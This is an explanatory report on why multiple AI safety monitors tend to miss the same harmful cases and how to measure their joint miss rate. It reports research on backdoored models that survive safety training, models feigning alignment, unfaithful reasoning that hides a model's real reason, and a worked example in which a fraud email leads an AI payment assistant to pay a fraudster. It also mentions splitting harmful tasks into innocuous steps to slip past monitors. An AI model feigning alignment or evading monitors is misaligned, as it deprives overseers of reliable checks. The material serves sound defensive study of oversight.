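Dung and Mai cite evidence that tests can mislead in this way. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues worked with a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove the behaviour. A test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had built the behaviour in, so the experiment shows that a hidden fault can survive training but not that one is likely to arise by itself. On that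 question, Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues as tentative evidence that capable models may pretend to share their developers' goals.

A model can also change after testing. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many other areas. A developer that adjusts a model for one purpose should not assume that earlier tests still describe it. None of these experiments measured how often the models in use in late 2026 behave differently outside tests, but they are reason enough to list the assumption that models behave the same way in both settings beside every monitor that relies on it.

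Another common assumption is that a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering, reflects what it does. A classifier that scans this text, a language model that judges it and a person who reads a summary of it all depend on this assumption. If the model omits its real reason, all three may miss the same case. Claude Code's judge depends less on the assumption because it sees the assistant's commands but not its explanations.

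Ghanem's evidence on this point is a study by Ullah and colleagues, who tested eight models on finding security flaws in code. They found the models' judgements inconsistent and unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons did not match how a model reached its answer. Trivial renaming changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. If a new name changes the verdict while the explanation discusses only the logic of the code, the explanation omits something that affected the verdict. GPT-4 is an old model and the task was specialised, so these figures should not be applied to current models. But a tester can easily repeat the method by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes while the explanation stays the same.

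### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai did a similar exercise for methods of making AI models safe in the first place. They chose seven techniques to represent the main approaches and listed seven general failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They then used published research to judge whether each technique was exposed to each failure mode.

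Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. In training from human feedback, the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and in training from AI feedback, another model supplies the ratings. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a more capable model. Representation engineering is also easy to add. It finds the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and alters it.

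The other three would require larger changes. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger AI on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

| Failure mode | Exposed techniques | Unclear |
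|---|---|---|
| Safety training carries over dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
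| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Safety costs more than developers will accept | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The most widely shared failure mode, which affects six of the seven techniques, is that a model learns to behave well in training but generalizes dangerously to new situations. The three techniques that fit current training have five failure modes in common, so using all three provides much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only the generalization failure, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

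The paper's discussion differs from its table in three places. It treats extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear, and it says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which the table rules out. Going by the discussion, five techniques are exposed to feigned good behaviour instead of four. The most widely shared failure mode is the same either way, but the differences show how much these classifications depend on judgement.

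Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is entirely theoretical. An entry in the table means that a technique could fail under some condition, but it doesn't show how likely the condition or the failure is, so a technique with one entry could be more dangerous than one with five. A different list of failure modes would also give different totals.

They leave monitoring out of scope, so their results can't be used to estimate the joint miss rate of two monitors. The method still applies, with monitors in place of techniques. The concern about new situations also applies, at least to monitors that learn from examples. A classifier and a probe trained on last year's attacks may both miss a new kind of attack.

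### Three monitors that look different

Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant pay its suppliers and has three monitors: a text classifier from one vendor, a language-model judge from another, and an accountant who reviews every payment above £10,000. The three use different methods and work in different places. To complete its list of what they share, the hospital asks both vendors which base model they use and finds out where each monitor gets its information.

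| Dependency | Classifier | Judge | Accountant | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Vendor A | Vendor B | Hospital staff | None |
| Location | Cloud region in Ireland | Cloud region in Germany | Hospital office | None |
| If unavailable | Payment waits | Payment waits | A colleague reviews it | No shared service |
| Input | Payment log | Payment log | Payment log | All three |
| Base model | Open model M | Open model M | None | Classifier and judge |
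| Standard of judgement | Past cases of fraud | Written payment policy | Knowledge of the suppliers | None |
| Main assumption | New fraud resembles old fraud | The policy covers the case | Unusual payments stand out | None |

The log records each supplier's name, the amount and a short description, but not the bank account that received the money. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails the assistant and asks it to use a new account. The assistant pays the next invoice, for £14,000, into that account. The log shows a familiar supplier and a normal amount, so all three monitors let the payment through. None of them has broken down, so the hospital learns of the problem only when the real supplier asks for its money.

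The shared base model is a less certain danger. Model M might too rarely flag payments described as "correction of earlier error", and both vendors' products might have inherited that weakness, though the vendors might equally have trained it away. The hospital would have to test both products on the same payments to find out. Until then, it should be most careful with payments below £10,000, because the accountant never sees them and the two monitors that check them share a base model and a log.

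Replacing the classifier or the judge would mean finding a vendor with a different base model, moving the data and testing the new product. Adding the account number to the log, with an alert when it changes, would take much less work and would give all three monitors a chance to catch the fraud. A fourth monitor reading the existing log would also have approved the £14,000 payment.

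## Why separately built checkers make the same mistakes

Even if the hospital gives each monitor its own records and base model, so that no dependency appears twice in its inventory, the monitors could still let the same payments through. The inventory lists what each monitor depends on, but it can't show which cases each one is likely to get wrong. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with programs that different people had written separately.

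### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, a form of software redundancy, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority answer. Identical copies of one program would not protect against a mistake in the code, because every copy would contain it. Supporters expected separately written versions to contain different mistakes and so fail on different inputs.

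Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that receives a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile.

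Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, since a shared set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million new random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or got any of its 241 output values wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

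Some pairs of programs had much more strongly correlated failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all cases, but as a backup it would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures.

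Some of the students made the same mistakes. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to calculate the angle at one of them and see whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the task required.

Programs also failed together when the same awkward input triggered a different mistake in each, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

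### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had followed no common development standard, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

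Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-language experiment had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. The experiment's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

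Their best evidence was a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its programmers followed a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. That team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Its result largely answers the complaint about method, but not the one about size, since all of these experiments used small programs.

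Extra versions still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from about 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in a million, an improvement of roughly 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

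According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used diverse software in the A320 and later families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, and Boeing considered that contact an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Separation may therefore prevent programmers from copying each other's errors while making it harder for anyone to notice an error in the requirements they all work from.

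For the most critical software, testing cannot show whether separately built programs fail independently. Regulators expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours, and no experiment could run long enough to measure how often two such programs fail together. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

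### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two programs can fail together even if their authors never met and used nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before the longer report on the 27 programs appeared.

Their argument starts with everyone who might have written the program. θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on input x. This share is close to zero for an easy input but might be 0.3 for an awkward arrangement of points.

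Now choose two of these programmers at random. Neither choice affects the other, so the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate of double failures, average this square over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the numbers are the same, and the difference is the variance:

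P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin comes up tails half the time overall. But both come up tails in 26% of tosses (the average of 16% and 36%), not the 25% expected if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

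Two AI monitors usually differ more than two programmers from the same group, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Let a(x) be the probability that monitor A misses case x, and b(x) the probability that monitor B does. If nothing else links their misses on a given case, then

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if B tends to do badly on the cases where A does badly, and negative if B tends to do well on them. Ghanem uses this form of the equation for an AI model that writes software and another that checks it.

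Suppose 95% of harmful cases are easy and 5% are hard. Each monitor misses 1% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, each misses 95 of the 9,500 easy cases and 250 of the 500 hard ones, for a total of 345, or 3.45%. Multiplying 3.45% by itself gives a predicted joint miss rate of 0.12%, or 12 cases.

The correct calculation treats the two groups separately. About 1 of the easy cases (1% of 1% of 9,500) and 125 of the hard ones (a quarter of 500) get past both monitors. The joint miss rate is 1.26%, more than ten times the prediction, and the covariance accounts for 1.14 percentage points of it.

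The two monitors are independent within each group, and the dependence appears only when the groups are combined into one overall miss rate. A case that A missed is probably hard, because 250 of A's 345 misses are hard cases. B therefore misses 37% of the cases that A missed, compared with 3.45% of all cases. In the Claude Code approval study, human testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, which suggests the same pattern.

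The result also depends on how common the hard cases are. If attackers learn which requests are hard to recognise and half of all harmful cases become hard, each monitor will miss 25.5% and the pair will miss 12.5%. The joint miss rate is then ten times what it was, although neither monitor has changed.

Monitors with a low average miss rate can still have correlated misses, because the covariance depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across inputs. In a hypothetical example by Eckhardt and Lee, 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, while the very hardest caused one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. Getting the system failure rate below 1 in a billion by majority vote would take five versions if failures were independent, but seventeen under their model.

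If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding more programs to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely. Monitors avoid this problem if any one of them can stop an action, because adding a monitor cannot make the group miss something it would otherwise have caught.

The model explains why failures coincide, but it is hard to use for prediction. Nobody knows θ(x) for every input, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the quantities needed to calculate how far a given system falls short of independence are difficult to estimate. The model also describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

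### Monitors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one group and so found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods. They showed that using diverse methods can make simultaneous failures less likely, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. Ghanem notes that two such versions can, in principle, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

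Suppose, as in the previous example, that each monitor misses half of its 500 hard cases and 1% of the rest, but that the two monitors no longer have the same hard cases. Each still misses 3.45% of cases overall, but the share of cases that both miss depends on how many hard cases they have in common.

| Hard cases in common | Cases both miss, out of 10,000 | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.06% |
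| 25 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 250 | 66 | 0.66% |
| 500 | 126 | 1.26% |

With 25 hard cases in common, the pair does exactly as well as independence predicts, because two random sets of 500 out of 10,000 would share 25 on average. With none in common, it does twice as well. The individual miss rates are the same in every row, so they cannot be used to tell which row describes a real pair of monitors.

A designer could try to give two monitors different weaknesses by pairing a classifier that handles coded language poorly with a fixed rule that blocks certain actions regardless of wording. But using different methods does not guarantee different weaknesses. If someone splits a harmful task into twenty harmless-looking steps, monitors that check one step at a time may all miss it, whatever method they use.

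### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Recruiting 27 programmers is expensive, but AI models can now write dozens of versions of a program quickly. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile-interceptor experiment by giving the original specification to five coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. The agents ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

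Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. Two or more programs still failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Using different languages didn't remove the problem. Within each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 cases, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the conditions require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two points. This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

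Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases. This was only a little less common when the two programs came from different agents (55% of pairs) than when they came from the same agent (65%). The 11 programs that were written with OpenAI's Codex and passed the acceptance tests never failed, so some models did avoid the mistake.

Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures. At least 10,000 of those failures were on cases that every other program got right. Voting was good at removing errors that only one program made, but it did nothing about the circle mistake when two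 members of a group shared it.

The experiment used a single task that has been public for decades, so the models may have seen the specification, or attempts at it, in their training data. A few failures came from an ambiguity in the specification that let a program reasonably differ from the reference program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages. Unlike agents, the models in that study could not run their code and correct it.

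Nogueira and colleagues first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Among the remaining programs, they paired those that failed at least one test and calculated how many failures each pair would share if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Because the calculation treats all the tests in each group as equally hard, it can't distinguish shared failures caused by tests that are hard for all models from those caused by habits that only some models share.

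Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, these figures dropped to 27% and 24%. Changing the model mattered most, changing the programming language mattered less, and changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

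The improvement depended heavily on which models were combined. The two models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the available improvement in groups of five, though even they failed together more often than they would by chance. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%. A developer who can make only one improvement may do better to replace a weak component than to add another.

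Programs can fail different tests because of the same mistake, so test results alone can make them look more varied than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs, including 34 for a problem about whether equal values on a grid are connected. The 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

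### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another.

On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

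Kim and colleagues then estimated which features go with shared errors. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company shared wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On the second, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often. When two models were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy (better than about five in six models, if accuracy follows a bell curve), they shared wrong answers about 5 points more often than two average models on the first leaderboard and 13.5 points more often on the second.

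Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for a simple problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they are independent, because both will usually be right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides by the largest excess possible:

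similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that each rate a different answer as slightly more likely count as fairly similar.

The same paper tested models as judges, which is closer to monitoring. Nine models read free-text answers to exam questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama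 got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking another's. If both models had chosen the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those made by the same company. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches might likewise overlook the errors they share, but these experiments scored exam answers, not dangerous behaviour.

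All of this depends on having questions with known answers, which developers often lack. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they used a compression program to measure how much smaller two answers became when compressed together instead of separately, because texts with shared patterns compress better together. They then shuffled the contents of each answer and repeated the measurement to remove the part of the result that came only from length and from which characters the models used.

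Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with fewer patterns in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks they tried. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the difference in patterns was held constant.

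Tieman and Markou also used their measure to choose groups of five models. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of equal ability. The measure could help a developer shorten a list of candidate monitors before paying for labelled tests, but it is too weak to certify a pair as independent.

### Known and suspected causes

Hard cases are the best-established cause of shared mistakes. Mathematically, uneven difficulty is enough to make failures coincide, and the higher overlap on edge cases is consistent with this. There is also direct evidence for shared methods, because researchers read the faulty programs and found the same wrong circle or the same slow algorithm in many of them. They know what the mistake was in those cases, but not why so many models made it.

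Shared training data is a plausible reason, but these studies do not establish it, because none of them trained models on deliberately different data and compared their errors. Two models from the same company probably share more data than two from different companies, but they also share training methods and staff. The features that Kim and colleagues considered left between 38% and 66% of the variation in shared errors unexplained. The students of 1986 also made geometry mistakes, and they had no training data in the modern sense, so the circle mistake may come from something in the task that is difficult for both people and models. The models may equally have learned the mistake from code that people wrote.

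It is also uncertain whether better models fail more alike. Kim and colleagues found that they do, as did Goel and colleagues, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures were the least like those of other models. The studies measured different things. If two programs fail the same test with different wrong outputs, Nogueira and colleagues would count a shared failure, but Kim and colleagues would not count a shared wrong answer. Errors in the answer keys could also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that both answer a question correctly would count as sharing a mistake if the key is wrong.

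Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and short programs, and some of the figures do not apply to monitors. A monitor that either allows or blocks an action can miss a harmful case only by allowing it. Two such monitors that miss the same case must therefore give the same wrong answer, so the 60% agreement on wrong answers in multiple-choice tests cannot be used to estimate how often both will miss a harmful case. Unlike exams, monitoring also involves people who search for cases the monitors will miss.

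The seven defences tested around one model also had correlated failures, which is more direct evidence. Given this test and the experiments on programs, independence is a poor starting assumption for two monitors, even if they come from different companies. The results do not provide a correction factor, because some pairs in the experiments described here shared all of one member's failures and others shared very few.

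## Measuring whether two monitors miss the same cases

To measure how much two monitors' misses overlap, a developer runs both on the same harmful cases and counts how many both miss. Most of the difficulty is finding enough cases.

### Collecting the cases

The developer needs cases known to be harmful, such as past incidents or attacks that testers wrote for the purpose. Ghanem's procedure for software flaws works equally well for monitors. The set should cover every type of harm that matters and include harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones, so that the developer can measure false alarms. Some harmful cases should come from the AI system that the monitors will watch and some from elsewhere, because a monitor may be worse at spotting the mistakes of a model that resembles it.

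The cases need to come from more than the monitors' own alarms, because a case that both monitors missed raised no alarm, so nobody examined it and it will not be in the records. Medical researchers face the same problem when only patients with at least one positive test get a definitive examination. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a study has no data on how many patients with two negative tests were ill.

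The developer then fixes each monitor's alarm threshold and runs both monitors on every case, including those the first monitor would normally stop before they reached the second. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful cases, monitor A misses 100, monitor B misses 50, and both miss 25.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| A catches | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

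B misses 5% of all cases, so if the misses were independent, it would miss 5 of the 100 cases that A missed. It actually misses 25 of them, but under 3% of the cases that A caught. Anyone who relies on B as a backup for A should therefore expect it to miss a quarter of the cases that A misses.

### Checking the result

Another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different count, so the result needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the choice of cases. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is 1.6% to 3.7%, or 16 to 37 cases in 1,000. If the monitors' misses were independent, we would expect 5 cases, well below that range. B's miss rate on the cases that A missed is less certain (17% to 35%) because A missed only 100 cases.

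Someone should also read all 25 joint misses, because if a tester labels a harmless case as harmful and both monitors correctly allow it, it will look like a joint miss. If 10 of the 25 are mislabelled in this way, removing them leaves 990 cases, of which A misses 90, B misses 40 and both miss 15. That is still about four times the number of joint misses expected if the monitors' misses were independent, but the joint miss rate drops from 2.5% to 1.5%.

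The next step is to repeat the table for each type of harm. Ghanem points out that a checker can be independent of its partner on one class of flaw and correlated with it on another. The 1,000 cases might divide like this:

| Type of request | Cases | A misses | B misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 800 | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coded language | 200 | 80 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

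Nearly all the joint misses involve coded language. Much of the overlap arises because both monitors read it poorly, but even within that group they miss 24 cases together, compared with the 16 expected if their misses were independent. A third monitor would therefore be most useful if it could read coded language. Ghanem also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either monitor's model, vendor or fine-tuning changes.

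### Two real comparisons

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of two programs that sorted 82,332 records of network traffic by how serious a threat they posed. One program took a vote among 500 decision trees, and the other looked up the five most similar past records. The first was wrong on 19.3% of the records and the second on 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. When the first program made a mistake, the second was also wrong about 69% of the time.

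These errors include false alarms as well as misses, so they do not give a joint miss rate. The two programs used very different methods, but both were trained on the same records and used the same 30 measurements from each record. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected joint errors is narrow, from 3.50 to 3.59, because there were so many records.

Two monitors can also miss only slightly more cases together than independence predicts. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran seven monitors on the same 344 harmful requests, which an AI model had refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed more requests together than independence predicts, but usually not many more. Both monitors in the best pair missed the same 163 requests, with an interval of 145 to 180. Independence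 predicts 149, which is inside that interval, so chance could explain the difference for that pair. Most of these requests were hard for the monitors to catch, which probably left less variation in difficulty to make their misses coincide.

### The formula for joint misses

The error correlation puts the overlap on a common scale. Let p be A's miss rate, q be B's miss rate and r the correlation between their misses. Then

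joint miss rate = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q)).

The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is what correlation adds. The equation holds exactly for any two monitors because it rearranges the definition of correlation. In the worked table, the joint miss rate is 0.025 and p × q is 0.005, so correlation adds 0.020. Dividing 0.020 by the square root, 0.065, gives r ≈ 0.31.

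Correlation changes the count in every cell by the same amount. Independence predicts 5 joint misses, 95 cases that only A misses, 45 that only B misses and 855 that both catch. The real table has 20 more cases in each cell where the monitors agree and 20 fewer in each cell where they disagree. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this pattern to write all four cells for a pair of medical tests.

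The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, because a case that gets past both monitors gets past the better one. It also can't be less than p + q − 1, though this matters only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. For A and B, it must be between 0 and 5%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using these limits instead of a single estimate unless someone has demonstrated independence.

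Because of the upper limit, r often can't reach 1. Even if all of B's 50 misses were among A's 100, the largest possible overlap, r would be only 0.69. A correlation of 0.31 is a little under half of that maximum, and represents 20 of the 45 extra joint misses that these two miss rates allow.

### Why a modest correlation matters more when misses are rare

The table applies the formula to two equally good monitors with a correlation of 0.3.

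| Each monitor misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss with r = 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 6.7 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 times |

As two monitors improve, the share of harmful cases that both would miss by chance shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the share added by correlation shrinks only in proportion to the miss rate. If r is 0.3 and both monitors miss 1% of harmful cases, monitor B misses about 31% of the cases that monitor A misses. If both miss 0.1%, B still misses about 30% of the cases that A misses. For two good monitors with similar miss rates, r is therefore roughly the share of one monitor's misses that the other also misses.

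The second row matches a measured example. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two steps of an AI security agent each fail about 5% of the time. Both would fail 0.25% of the time if the steps failed independently, but the measured correlation raises this to 1.67%. If the agent needs both steps to work, the correlation helps slightly by lowering the chance of at least one failure from 9.75% to 8.33%.

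### How many cases are enough

Two good monitors may have no joint misses in a test even if their true joint miss rate is above zero. If that rate is j, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n harmful cases is (1 − j)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ j. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs to test about 30,000 harmful cases and find no joint misses.

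*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons the same rule. After n operations without a particular complication, its rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. *R-BED* lists the exact number of clean trials needed for less demanding targets: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Public test sets are often much smaller than 30,000 cases. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a perfect score on 520 cases establishes only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 175. Kaur compared eight test suites against this kind of sample-size requirement and found them large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

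Even a very good pair of monitors can fail the test by chance. A pair with a true joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of at least one joint miss in 30,000 cases. A single joint miss would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300, and the developer would need roughly 47,000 cases in total, with no further joint misses, to bring the limit back below 1 in 10,000.

The cases also have to be independent of each other and similar to the inputs the monitors will receive in use. A developer who rewords 300 attacks a hundred times each has 30,000 texts, but a monitor that misses one version of an attack will probably miss many others, so the texts may provide little more evidence than 300 cases would. Attackers who search for weak spots can make the real joint miss rate much higher than the measured one.

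If B is slow or expensive, for example because it is a person, the developer can give B only the harmful cases that A missed. If A misses 1 in 100 harmful cases, it will miss about 300 out of 30,000. If B catches all 300, its miss rate on such cases is probably below 1%, so the joint miss rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000. But the developer still has to collect 30,000 harmful cases for A, and this test does not measure B's overall miss rate or the correlation between the two monitors' misses.

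For this measurement, the number of harmful cases matters much more than the total number of cases. Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients who had taken the same bowel-cancer test twice, only 10 of whom had cancer. The first test caught 9 of the 10. If the second had been equally good and independent of the first, the two together should have caught 99% of cancers. The second test also missed the one cancer the first missed, so together they still caught 90%. With only 10 cancers, the interval around that figure runs from 60% to 98%. The repeat test may well be less useful than independence suggests, but one missed cancer is too little data to tell how much less.

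### Text answers and probes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the joint miss formula to study what they call false agreement, when two AI models both accept a false claim as true. They tested 15 models with publicly available weights from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters.

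The claims came from five public datasets. Geometry of Truth contains short factual statements, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages of text. The task in RTE is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and in IMDB it is to judge whether a film review is positive. There were 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

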